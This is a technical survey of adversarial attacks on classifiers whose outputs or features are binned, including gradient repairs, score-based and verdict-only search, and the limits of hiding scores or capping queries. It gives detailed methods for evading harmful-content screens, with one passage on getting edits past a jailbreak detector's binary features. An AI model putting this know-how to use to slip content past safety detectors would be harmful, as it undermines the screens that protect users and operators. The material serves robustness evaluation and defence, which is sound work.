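The attacker tests "agreeable" and "nice" and keeps "nice", although the estimate for "nice" was lower. The next round starts from "The film was nice" with a new gradient, and the attack continues until the label flips or the attacker has made all the allowed changes.

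The gradient can also pick the positions to change and leave the choice of replacements to the classifier's score. In the gradient-guided greedy search of Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, each round finds the five words with the longest gradient vectors. It then tries combinations of allowed paraphrases for those words and keeps the combination that scores highest for the wrong label. Lei and colleagues compared this with two older methods on three convolutional text classifiers, allowing changes to 20% of the words. These were the success rates:

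| Task | First-order estimate alone | Score alone, one word at a time | Gradient picks words, score picks replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-news detection | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Spam filtering | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp review sentiment | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

The combined method also took about a quarter as long as the score-only search. Lei and colleagues attribute the weak results in the first column to the fact that synonyms can have distant embeddings, while a gradient describes only the area near the current embedding. Part of the advantage in the last column came from an unusual set-up in which the classifiers randomly dropped 5% of their units at test time. This could hide the small gain from replacing one word but not the larger gain from replacing five.

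### What a zero gradient breaks

If a classifier bins every input to its final layers, **g**ᵢ is zero at every position, so the estimate for every swap is also zero. All candidates tie and their ranking is arbitrary; software may order them by vocabulary position, for example. HotFlip's beam search ranks sequences of changes by the sum of their estimates, so every sequence also scores zero.

Even when the gradient is zero, an attacker can run the classifier on candidate swaps and see whether any of them crosses a bin edge and changes the score, so the attack degrades towards random search. If 1% of the available swaps would flip the label, testing 20 at random finds at least one of them 18% of the time. A fixed tie-breaking rule can do worse, because it may propose the same useless swaps in every round.

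Gradient-guided greedy search is weakened less by a zero gradient. It can no longer use the gradient to choose which five words to change, but it still tries combinations of replacements, and five replacements together may cross a discretisation boundary that none of them would cross alone.

The closest measurement of how much an arbitrary ranking weakens an attack comes from Ebrahimi and colleagues, who also ran a greedy attacker that tried random character changes on their news classifier. It succeeded less often than the gradient-guided attack. They then trained classifiers on the altered texts from each attack. The full attack still succeeded 95.63% of the time after training on the random changes, compared with 69.32% after training on the gradient-guided ones. The news classifier had a smooth score, so the random attacker could at least detect small improvements, which it could not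 do on a plateau.

Evaluators who suspect that the gradient is zero therefore replace it with a useful one. The four common ways to do this can each fail differently.

### The straight-through estimator

The simplest fix is the straight-through estimator, which runs the step forwards as usual but treats its slope as 1 when computing the gradient. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The estimator was designed to train networks whose units switch on or off.

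The binned sport classifier, whose logit is 4*q* − 2.2, gives a text with *x* = 0.612 a score of 0.550. Replacing the binning step's slope of zero with 1 makes the slope of the score 0.550 × 0.450 × 4 × 1, or about 0.99, almost the same as without bins. An attacker who lowers *x* by 0.01 at a time reaches 0.602, where the score is unchanged, and then 0.592, where the text passes.

The ranking of swaps also comes back. Suppose three swaps would move *x* to 0.592, 0.607 and 0.622.

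| *x* after the swap | Estimated change in logit, exact gradient | Estimated change in logit, straight-through | Actual change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.592 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.4 |
| 0.607 | 0 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 0.622 | 0 | +0.04 | 0 |

None of the straight-through estimates is accurate, but they put the useful swap first.

The attacker also has to continue through steps that seem to achieve nothing. An attack that stops when the score fails to improve would have stopped at 0.602. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) measured a related effect on models that turn images into codebook entries. The attack, a variant of PGD, followed straight-through gradients and used a loss to select its strongest result. Computing the loss from the vectors before quantisation, rather than after, left the gradients unchanged but made the attack stronger in nearly every case.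 In the sport example, this means judging progress by *x*, which falls at every step, rather than *q*.

The estimator is biased, so its errors don't average out to zero. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* reports that it has the right sign for a single layer of on/off units, but not necessarily when the gradient passes through several layers. Training results suggest that the choice of substitute slope can matter a great deal. In *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), networks that used the identity rule in their hidden layer stalled below about 93% accuracy, while networks that used a different estimator in that layer exceeded 98%. These results come from training rather than attacks, but both depend on the gradient pointing in the right direction.

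The identity rule also ignores how far a value is from its threshold. The jailbreak detectors of Gallifant and colleagues set a bit to 1 when a feature's total exceeds 1. Suppose two features have equal weights and totals of 9.0 and 1.05. If one edit lowers the first total by 0.5 and another lowers the second by 0.1, the first edit scores five times as high under the straight-through estimator. But only the second edit switches off a bit, because it lowers the total to 0.95.

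*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that some authors use "straight-through" for the identity rule, and others for an estimator derived from a probabilistic model of units that fire at random. The statement that an attack "used a straight-through estimator" may therefore not identify which gradient the attack followed.

### Approximating the step on the backward pass

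The straight-through estimator treats the discretisation step as the identity on the backward pass, which works poorly if the step's output does not resemble its input. Athalye and colleagues generalised the method into Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker runs the real step on the forward pass and uses the gradient of a differentiable approximation on the backward pass.

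They used that special case to bypass two defences for image classifiers, one that reduces the number of colour levels and one that applies JPEG compression. BPDA also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% for PixelDefend, which adjusts an image before classifying it. PixelDefend's developers had claimed 46%.

Using the approximation on the forward pass as well makes the attack much weaker. Athalye and colleagues found that it failed completely against PixelDefend. With the sport classifier, for example, removing the bins from both passes means attacking the unbinned classifier, which flags every text with *x* of at least 0.55. If the attacker may lower *x* by no more than 0.02, the attack ends at 0.592 and reports failure, although the real classifier would let that text pass. If the real classifier rounded up instead, its boundary would be at 0.5, and the attack might stop at 0.549 and report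 success, although the classifier would still flag the text.

Because every BPDA step is slightly wrong, the attack often needs more steps than an ordinary one, and a tester who stops early will overestimate the defence. The approximation can also be too poor for more steps to help. Defense-GAN, for example, replaces a picture of a handwritten digit with a similar one that a generative network can produce. BPDA succeeded on only 45% of the images. However, Athalye and colleagues also found misclassified images that the network could produce, and a perfect version of the defence would pass these on unchanged. They concluded that the remaining accuracy came from imperfections in how Defense-GAN searches for the replacement, and that the principle behind it offered no protection.

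### Soft quantisers

A soft quantiser replaces each sharp edge with a steep but smooth slope. If *w* is the bin width and σ the sigmoid, a soft version of rounding down is

$$q_T(x)=w\sum_{k\ge 1}\sigma\!\left(\frac{x-kw}{T}\right)$$

Each term rises from 0 to 1 around one bin edge. The temperature *T* controls how gradually it rises, and as *T* approaches zero the function approaches the original staircase. With *w* = 0.1, its slope at two points is as follows:

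| Temperature | Slope at *x* = 0.612, close to an edge | Slope at *x* = 0.65, in the middle of a bin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.78 | 0.13 |
| 0.001 | 0.0006 | Less than 10⁻¹⁹ |

At a temperature of 0.1, the soft quantiser is almost a straight line, so it behaves like the identity rule and also ignores how far a value is from an edge. At 0.01, the slope is much larger near an edge, which would correct the mistake with the totals of 9.0 and 1.05. At 0.001, the gradient is almost zero again, and a tester who tried only this temperature might mistake that for robustness. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026), which uses soft choices to fit simulations of random reactions, describes the same trade-off, in which higher temperatures give smoother gradients but a less accurate approximation of the discrete process.

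When the step chooses one item from a list, as a codebook does, the soft version gives every item a weight by applying softmax to the item scores divided by *T*. The attacker can combine this with the real choice **y** on the forward pass. If **ỹ** holds the soft weights, the program computes

$$\mathbf{y}_{\text{ST}}=\mathrm{stopgrad}(\mathbf{y}-\tilde{\mathbf{y}})+\tilde{\mathbf{y}}$$

where stopgrad tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant. Going forwards, **ỹ** cancels and leaves the hard choice. Going backwards, the constant has no slope, so the gradient is that of the soft weights. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) calls a version of this the straight-through estimator too, and notes that it is still biased.

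### Smooth surrogate models

An attacker can also avoid the step by attacking a similar model without bins, then submitting the altered text to the target model. This works when the two models share weaknesses. In the sport example, an attack on the unbinned classifier moves *x* below 0.55, and every such text also passes the binned classifier.

Huang and colleagues go further and write that these transfer attacks are often more successful against quantised models than against full-precision ones. Lin and colleagues' transfer results on CIFAR-10 fit that claim, but their two quantised networks were only about 4 and 6 percentage points less accurate than the full-precision one. Those networks classify photographs, so the result may not carry over to text classifiers.

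A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the surrogate may have learned different features. Attacking through a substitute can also easily change the text too much. In *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024) trained an encoder that turns a news item into a continuous vector and a decoder that turns the vector back into text. They moved the vector one step along the gradient and decoded the result. The success rate ranged from 0% for turning sport into business news to 27.7% for turning it into world news.

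The decoder often changed the story even without an attack. For example, it turned an item about Olympic cyclists into one about Indian cricket. A successful attack therefore shows that the classifier gives different labels to two similar machine-written texts, which is a weaker result than making it mislabel a faithful rewording of the original.

### Thermometer encoding

The best-documented case of a discretising defence that failed against attacks repaired in these ways comes from image classification. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy et al., 2018) proposed replacing each pixel value with a row of bits. With ten levels, each bit records whether the value exceeds one of ten evenly spaced thresholds, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The ones extend further along the row as the value increases, like the rising column in a thermometer, so similar values get similar rows.

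Thermometer encoding was meant to make the network less linear. In a nearly linear network, tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the score. A workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding* argues that separate bits let the network use different weights for different ranges of brightness, and that this would still happen with 256 levels, when the encoding discards no information. The defence therefore did not depend on the bins absorbing the attacker's changes, and the bins in the experiments were too narrow to absorb many of them. With 16 levels, each bin was 0.0625 wide. On CIFAR-10 the attacker could move each pixel by 0.031, which is enough to reach a neighbouring bin from about 99% of the positions inside a bin.

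Because the encoding has no useful gradient, its developers designed an attack called Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA). It gives each pixel a set of soft weights over the levels, follows the gradient with respect to those weights, and converts them to a single level at the end. This soft quantiser also replaces the encoding on the forward pass while the attack runs. On CIFAR-10 the attack took seven steps.

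Buckman and colleagues combined the encoding with adversarial training, using LS-PGA to make adversarial examples for the network to learn from during training. They reported that this raised the best accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10, and from 93.20% to 94.30% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

One of their own results should have raised doubts. LS-PGA had full access to the defended network but only reduced its accuracy to 80%, while adversarial images made against an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced it to 67%.

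Athalye and colleagues attacked the same defence with BPDA. They kept the real encoding on the forward pass but replaced each threshold test on the backward pass with a ramp, min(max(*x* − *k*/*l*, 0), 1), where *k*/*l* is the threshold. The ramp is zero below the threshold and has a slope of 1 above it, so every bit that is on passes a gradient back to the pixel.

| Network on CIFAR-10, pixel changes up to 0.031 | Accuracy under LS-PGA | Accuracy under BPDA |
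|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

The encoding alone gave no measurable protection. Without adversarial training, accuracy fell to 1% when the attacker could change each pixel by no more than 0.015.

Under the attacks that Athalye and colleagues ran, adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy, 17 percentage points more than adversarial training combined with the encoding. They attribute the difference to training the combined defence only against LS-PGA, which does not teach a network to resist a stronger attack. The encoding may not be harmful in itself, and training the encoded network against BPDA might have closed the gap. However, the claimed improvement of nearly 30 points appeared only because the defence was tested with a weak attack.

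### Rescaled attacks on binary networks

Repairing the rounding step may not be enough if the network also has saturated outputs. Gupta and Ajanthan rescaled the logits of such networks by a constant *β*, which they chose in two ways. The first sets the average stretching factor of the Jacobian to 1, while keeping the probability of the correct class at least slightly below 1. The second tries a range of values for each image and picks the one that makes the gradient most sensitive to changes in the input.

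They tested both on networks with binary weights, and on networks whose activations were binary as well. For ResNet-18, a standard image network, the better of the two methods gave these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Training | Ordinary PGD | Rescaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Binary weights | Ordinary | 26.98% | 0.00% |
| Binary weights and activations | Ordinary | 8.57% | 0.03% |
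| Full precision | Adversarial | 48.73% | 47.17% |
| Binary weights | Adversarial | 41.34% | 40.67% |

The third row involves two repairs. Binary activations have a gradient of exactly zero, which rescaling cannot change, so the attack presumably used the straight-through gradients with which these networks were trained. With those gradients alone, the networks still appeared somewhat robust. On another architecture, VGG-16, apparent robustness was 78% with straight-through gradients alone, and rescaling reduced it to 0.01%.

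Rescaling made little difference in the last two rows, which suggests that adversarial training had produced real robustness. Binary weights did not add to this robustness, since the binary network was less accurate than the full-precision one under both attacks.

A badly chosen rescaling constant can make an attack weaker than it is without rescaling. With *β* fixed at 0.1, PGD left the adversarially trained full-precision network with 61.27% accuracy, over 12 points more than without rescaling. Changing the loss function can also restore gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that extreme confidence and limited numerical precision caused zero gradients in classifiers of ballot images, and restored the gradients with a loss based on differences between logits. On the network with binary weights and activations, accuracy under PGD with a loss of this kind was 4.57%, so the loss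 helped the attack less than rescaling did.

Gupta and Ajanthan also tried Square Attack, which searches without using gradients. It reduced the binary-weight network's accuracy to 0.41%, but left the network with binary activations at 21.45%, compared with 0.03% after the repaired gradient attack.

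## Search attacks that see only scores or verdicts

Square Attack is one of many attacks that rely only on submitting inputs to a classifier and reading its outputs. These attacks never compute a gradient, so a zero gradient does not hinder them. But many of them work by comparing scores, which gives them no guidance on a plateau, where all the scores are equal.

### Word substitution on a sentiment classifier

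Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, a score-based attack that later studies often use for comparison. It starts by deleting each word in turn and recording how far the score for the correct label falls:

$$I_i=F_y(X)-F_y(X_{\setminus i})$$

Here *F*ᵧ(*X*) is the score of text *X* for the correct label *y*, and *X*∖ᵢ is the text without its *i*-th word. If deleting the word changes the verdict, the attack also adds the rise in the new label's score.

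The attack then goes through the words from most to least important, skipping words such as "the". For each word, it lists up to 50 synonyms with similar embeddings, then removes those that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence too much according to a separate similarity model. It submits the sentence with each remaining synonym. If any flip the verdict, the attack keeps whichever of those leaves the sentence closest in meaning to the original, and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the synonym that gives the lowest score, if that is below the current score, and moves on to the next word.

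Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "A charming and gentle comedy" a score of 0.90 for "positive" and calls a review positive if its score is above 0.5.

| Word | Score without the word | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| gentle | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| comedy | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The attack first replaces "charming". The score is 0.91 with "delightful", 0.89 with "lovely" and 0.66 with "quaint", so the attack keeps "quaint". It then replaces "gentle" with "mild", which lowers the score to 0.47 and flips the verdict. This took ten queries: one for the original, five for the deletions, three for the first word and one for the second.

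Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each of several datasets. On IMDB, a set of long film reviews, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%, using an average of 1,134 queries per review. On MR, a set of single sentences from film reviews, it cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, using an average of 166 queries per sentence.

Synonym attacks often change the meaning of a text. Many readers would find "quaint and mild" less favourable than "charming and gentle", for example. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had people judge individual substitutions from four such attacks on BERT. They combined these judgements with a probabilistic analysis and estimated that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve the meaning. High success rates for word substitution therefore overstate how often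 an attacker could evade a screen while conveying the same message.

### Other ways to search

A text of *W* words with *T* synonyms for each has (*T* + 1)^*W* − 1 altered versions. With 20 words and five synonyms that is about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, so every attack has to choose which versions to try. New attacks often come with new rules about which synonyms to allow, so it is hard to tell whether a better result comes from the search or from looser rules. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) therefore ran several searches under the same rules.

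Plain greedy search tries every allowed swap at every position, keeps the best one and repeats. Beam search does the same from several texts at once. TextFooler's deletion ranking saves queries by fixing in advance the order in which words are replaced. PWWS also fixes the order, but it ranks each word by the product of the score change when an "unknown word" marker replaces it and the largest score change from any of its synonyms. It therefore has to test every synonym before it starts replacing words.

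Two other methods work on a population of altered texts. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposes a genetic algorithm that repeatedly picks pairs of texts, favouring those closest to fooling the classifier, then mixes their replacements and changes one more word. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) applies particle-swarm search to text. This search mixes each text with its own best version so far and with the best version found across the population.

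These are the results for BERT with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. The query counts are averages per successful attack.

| Search method | Success on Yelp reviews | Queries | Success on MR sentences | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 53.9% | 118 | 53.4% | 24 |
| Deletion ranking (TextFooler) | 54.3% | 238 | 54.0% | 40 |
| PWWS | 58.2% | 395 | 58.2% | 71 |
| Greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |
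| Beam search, eight texts | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 | 65.6% | 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

Replacing words in random order worked almost as well as ranking them first. Ranking mattered more with a larger source of substitutes. On Yelp, the attack then succeeded 91.9% of the time with deletion ranking and 72.3% with random order. But the random-order attack still used the score to choose each replacement, so it shows only what an attacker loses when the ranking is useless. A plateau in the score can make the choice of replacement useless too. Ranking words by deleting them, or by replacing them with unknown-word markers, generally worked as well as ranking by gradients. An attacker without gradients therefore loses little, as long as changing a single word changes the score.

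Yoo and colleagues found that beam search usually succeeded more often than the genetic algorithm, with fewer queries. A newer version of the genetic algorithm, described by Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, chooses replacements that fit the surrounding words and compares better with other attacks. In its best case, it reduced accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while an older attack called BAE reduced it to 27.6%. It changed nearly twice as many words as BAE, so part of the gain probably comes from altering the text more.

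A* search addresses a different question, which is how few changes are enough. Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, used it on a detector of automated Twitter accounts. The detector was a logistic regression that sorted numeric features, such as the number of replies, into 20 bins. A* keeps a list of partly altered accounts and always continues from the one with the smallest total of changes made so far plus a lower bound on the changes still required. Because the bound is never too high, the first evading account that the search selects is one of the cheapest possible. For a linear classifier the bound is easy to compute:

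$$h(\mathbf{x})=\frac{|f(\mathbf{x})|}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}$$

where *f* is the weighted sum, measured from the decision threshold, and ‖**w**‖ is the size of the weight vector under a norm that matches the cost of a change.

On average, 2.2 changes were enough to make the detector accept a bot. Binning did not stop the search, because each move shifts a feature into the next bin and so always changes the detector's input. A search guided by random numbers also found accounts that evaded the detector, at up to 11 times the minimum cost.

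These were account features, and Kulynych and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the detector's weights and bins. Someone rewording a text cannot move one feature by one bin at will. An attacker without the weights also has no lower bound. Uniform-cost search, which tries the lowest-cost combinations first, needs only the verdict and finds the minimum, but it quickly becomes impractical. Kulynych and colleagues estimate that exploring up to 30 steps with four possible moves at each would take 36 years at a billion combinations a second.

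### How plateaus produce ties

An ensemble of eight classifiers that reports the share voting "positive" has only nine possible scores, from 0/8 to 8/8. A word swap changes the score only if it changes the number of positive votes, and most single swaps are too small to do so.

Suppose one of the eight votes is "positive" whenever an internal sum is above zero, and the sum for the comedy review is 0.5. Replacing either "charming" or "gentle" would lower it by 0.3, and replacing both would bring it to −0.1 and flip the vote. But TextFooler tests one word at a time, and the score stays at 8/8 after each swap, so it discards both. The deletion test has the same problem. If no single deletion flips a vote, every word has an importance of zero and the words are ranked arbitrarily. In PWWS, both factors are zero.

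When every candidate synonym gives the same score, the result depends on the attack's rule for accepting a synonym. The original TextFooler keeps one only if it lowers the score, so it returns the text unchanged. The pseudocode that Yoo and colleagues give for the same kind of search has no such condition, so it replaces word after word at random and may eventually flip a vote. Two testers could therefore report quite different values of "accuracy under TextFooler" for the same binned classifier.

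Population methods handle ties better because they change several words at once. Singh and colleagues start each of their 60 texts with up to five replacements, and any of these combinations may cross an edge. If all 60 scores are still equal, the algorithm has no basis for choosing parents, so the search is random until a text crosses an edge.

Rounding a smooth score creates the same ties. A score reported to one decimal place has 11 levels, so a swap that lowers it from 0.94 to 0.86 looks like no change, while one that lowers it from 0.86 to 0.84 looks like a drop of 0.1.

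### Sign-activation networks

The largest apparent gains from ties are in Xue and Roshan (2024), *Accuracy of TextFooler black box adversarial attacks*. They trained small networks whose hidden units output only +1 or −1. Such networks have no useful gradient, so they changed a few weights at a time and kept each change that reduced the number of mistakes. They trained eight networks from different random starting points and took a majority vote. Each network had 20 hidden units and read the average of the embeddings of all words in the text.

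They then ran TextFooler on this ensemble and several other classifiers:

| Classifier | Yelp, clean | Yelp, attacked | Queries | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attacked | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-activation ensemble | 85% | 54% | 1,908 | 82% | 51% | 3,279 |
| Binary network trained with gradients | 85% | 32.3% | 1,622 | 83.8% | 21.5% | 2,301 |
| Random forest, eight trees | 77.7% | 7.5% | 935 | 76.7% | 11% | 1,823 |
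| Network with smooth (sigmoid) units | 87.3% | 0.2% | 500 | 85% | 0% | 686 |
| Convolutional network (CNN) | 94% | 1.1% | 492 | 89.2% | 0% | 524 |

The network with smooth units is a better comparison than the CNN for the sign-activation ensemble's 54% on Yelp, because it has the same size and the same averaged input, while the CNN reads words in order. The CNN's IMDB figures are also identical to those Jin and colleagues had published for their own CNN, so Xue and Roshan may have taken them from that paper. On Yelp, the smooth network did even worse than the CNN, which kept 1.1%, so something about the sign units, the training method or the votes made TextFooler less effective. Steps alone don't explain this, since a random forest is also flat between its thresholds and kept only 7.5%. On the short MR sentences, the sign-activation ensemble fell from 74% to 14%.

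A second experiment weakens the case that the steps provide robustness. Xue and Roshan built CNNs with sign activations, again with eight votes. The plain version's accuracy on IMDB fell from 84.9% to 0.2% after an average of 299 queries. An ordinary CNN fell to 0.3% after 301, so the steps neither protected the model nor slowed the attack. A variant that differed in one operation kept 67.9% accuracy. The plain version averages the +1 and −1 outputs over the whole text, while the variant adds up only the +1s, so four keywords count for as much in a long review as in a short one.

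Xue and Roshan argue that TextFooler relies on output probabilities and that a count of eight votes does not give it enough information. If they are right, the 54% on Yelp mostly reflects TextFooler's lack of guidance, and texts that fool the ensemble may be as easy to reach as before. But coarse vote counts alone can't explain why one CNN variant kept 67.9% and the other kept 0.2%, since both report eight votes. Adding up the +1s may make the classifier less sensitive to a few replaced words, or it may only make each network less likely to change its vote after a single swap, which would produce more ties.

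An attack that ignores the vote count could help separate these possibilities. If it also failed, the case for real robustness would be stronger. Xue and Roshan ran only TextFooler, so their results include no verdict-only test. They nevertheless suggest that such networks could lead to "fool proof models", which goes well beyond what one score-based attack can establish.

### Small differences and large steps

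Numerical features make it easier to see why some searches fail on a plateau and others do not. An attacker who can read scores but not gradients can estimate each slope by changing one feature slightly and measuring the effect on the loss *L*:

$$\hat g_j=\frac{L(\mathbf{x}+\delta\mathbf{e}_j)-L(\mathbf{x})}{\delta}$$

Here **e**ⱼ picks out feature *j* and δ is a small number. ZOO, which Bernhard and colleagues used to attack image classifiers with rounded activations, works this way. The estimate is zero unless the change crosses an edge, so shrinking δ only makes a zero more likely.

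A random search can take much larger steps. Suppose the attacker starts from *x* = 0.612 in the binned sport classifier and may change *x* by up to 0.03. A jump of 0.03 in a random direction has an even chance of landing on 0.582, where the score is 0.450 and the text passes. Square Attack makes such jumps in several features at once and keeps those that raise the loss. It uses the score only to check whether a jump helped, so flat regions between the edges matter less, as long as its jumps are wider than the cells.

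Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, compared the two methods on tree ensembles trained to detect phishing sites and network intrusions. Their data are not text. Each example is a row of numbers, such as the length of a web address or the number of bytes in a connection, and the attacks could change every number by up to 0.3 standard deviations. They summarised the results in a robustness index, which is the average accuracy as the allowed change ε grows from zero to that maximum:

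$$\mathrm{RI}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

The table gives the index for XGBoost. The last column covers HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the classifier's verdicts. It finds the decision boundary by repeatedly halving the distance to it, then samples nearby points to determine the next step.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
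|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| Network traffic (UNSW-NB15) | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| Connected devices (NF-ToN-IoT) | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| Encrypted traffic (HIKARI-2021) | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

Under ZOO alone, the phishing detector would seem almost impossible to fool. The number of queries does not explain this, because ZOO used 980 for each size of change on the phishing data and Square Attack only 150. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps did not lower the index on that dataset at all. HopSkipJump did more damage than ZOO on all four datasets even though it saw less of the classifier's output. (Its figures come from 120 examples rather than 300, so small differences mean little.)

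ZOO worked better against random forests, where the index fell as low as 0.654. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this to the averaging of many trees, which gives a smoother score. A forest's score still changes only in jumps, but their forests had deeper trees than their XGBoost models. Deeper trees can divide the input space into smaller cells, so more of ZOO's small test steps may have crossed a cell boundary.

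They also retrained the classifiers with extra examples made by Square Attack. For XGBoost on the phishing data, the index under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while clean accuracy fell by 0.001. Under ZOO the index fell from 0.977 to 0.928, so someone testing only with ZOO would have concluded that retraining had made the classifier slightly worse. Gains were smaller elsewhere, and the index for a random forest rose from 0.184 to 0.340 on the UNSW-NB15 data but fell from 0.769 to 0.720 on the phishing data. All these figures depend on the attacks chosen, unlike the results of methods that verify a tree ensemble for every allowed change.

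Part of the lesson should carry over to text, because a binned text classifier also has flat cells, but the effects may differ in size. An attacker rewording a sentence cannot shift every feature by a chosen amount, and Rajhans and Khawarev note that even in their own data some altered rows describe connections that could not exist.

### Attacks that see only the verdict

An attacker who sees only "flagged" or "not flagged" gets just two score levels from any classifier. Binning the features does not make this output any coarser, and attacks designed for two levels do not need the score to improve gradually.

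Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, do this by working backwards. Their attack has three stages:

1. It replaces words with random synonyms until the verdict flips, or until it has replaced 30% of the words. If the verdict has not flipped by then, the attack has failed.
2. It puts original words back one at a time, starting with those that bring the text closest to the original meaning, for as long as the verdict stays wrong.
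3. It uses a genetic algorithm to restore more words or find better synonyms. The algorithm maximises similarity to the original and rejects any text that the classifier gets right.

Although the classifier returns only a label, the attacker measures similarity with a separate model and so has a smooth quantity to improve. A plateau no longer matters once the first stage has found an input outside it.

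Maheshwary and colleagues compared their attack with TextFooler on the same kinds of classifier. For BERT, these were the results:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Words changed | Under verdict-only attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 90.0% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 96.5% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 5.2% | 6.4% |
| MR sentences | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 7.4% | 10.7% |
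| AG news topics | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 5.8% | 12.2% |
| Yahoo question topics | 79.1% | 18.2% | 17.7% | 8.0% | 4.5% |

Surprisingly, the verdict-only attack does better than TextFooler with less information. One likely reason is that it is less strict about synonyms. TextFooler rejects a replacement that makes the sentence too dissimilar from the original, while the verdict-only attack accepts any of the 50 nearest synonyms with the right part of speech and tries to raise the similarity afterwards. Yoo and colleagues warn about this kind of mismatch, so the table does not show that hiding the score helps an attacker, only that an attack can succeed without it.

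The quality of the altered texts is open to dispute here too. Human readers gave 96% of a sample of altered IMDB reviews the same label as the originals, which suggests that the sentiment usually survived. But in one published example, replacing "my computer" with "my machinery" in a question about protecting it caused BERT to change the question's label from technology to music. Most readers would still understand the altered question, though few would consider the two words synonyms.

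Later methods try to use fewer queries. *HQA-Attack* (2024) also restores original words first, then improves the remaining substitutes. *LBA* (2026) samples possible replacements instead of searching them all. It reports better results than earlier verdict-only attacks when the attacker has few queries, in tests on six language models and four datasets.

A failed verdict-only attack doesn't prove that a classifier is robust. The first stage of Maheshwary and colleagues' method replaces words with random synonyms, and if only one particular pair of synonyms flips the verdict, it may never find that pair. Gradient attacks can also find adversarial examples that a search misses. Gupta and Ajanthan's repaired gradient attack outperformed Square Attack on a network with binary activations.

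### Hiding scores and limiting queries

Operators of deployed classifiers have good reason to make searching harder. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, list published attacks on harmful-content detectors, including one that cut a misinformation detector's accuracy from 77.8% to 22.7%. A service can round its scores, withhold them, limit the number of queries or look for users who submit many similar texts. These measures can increase the effort an attack takes, but they don't change robust accuracy, because it depends only on verdicts and the verdict on each text stays the same.

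**Rounded scores** hide the small improvements that guide a search such as TextFooler. The attacker can respond by changing several words at once, by keeping tied replacements, or by treating the score as a verdict and using a verdict-only method. Rounding also has to cover every field in the reply, and Google's sample output leaves at least one field unrounded.

**Verdict-only replies** give the attacker no score, but the pseudocode of Maheshwary and colleagues suggests that getting a rough result without one does not take far more queries. For an IMDB review of average length, 215 words, the first stage makes up to about 65 queries and the second up to about 130. Against BERT, the texts after these two stages differed from the originals in 6.0% of their words, about the same as TextFooler's, although they were somewhat less similar in meaning. TextFooler averaged 1,134 queries on the same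 task. The genetic stage, which halves the number of changed words, takes many more queries because it can run for 100 rounds with 30 texts, and each change may test up to 50 synonyms.

**Query limits** affect attacks on long and short texts very differently. Deletion ranking uses one query per word before it tries any replacement, so a limit of 200 would stop TextFooler on an average IMDB review before the first swap. But on MR sentences, the random-order attack of Yoo and colleagues needed only 24 queries per success and still fooled BERT 53.4% of the time. A limit strict enough to prevent that would also affect people who use the service normally. A lower limit would raise the accuracy of Xue and Roshan's ensemble under attack, as they point out, but it would do the same for any classifier, including one with no defence.

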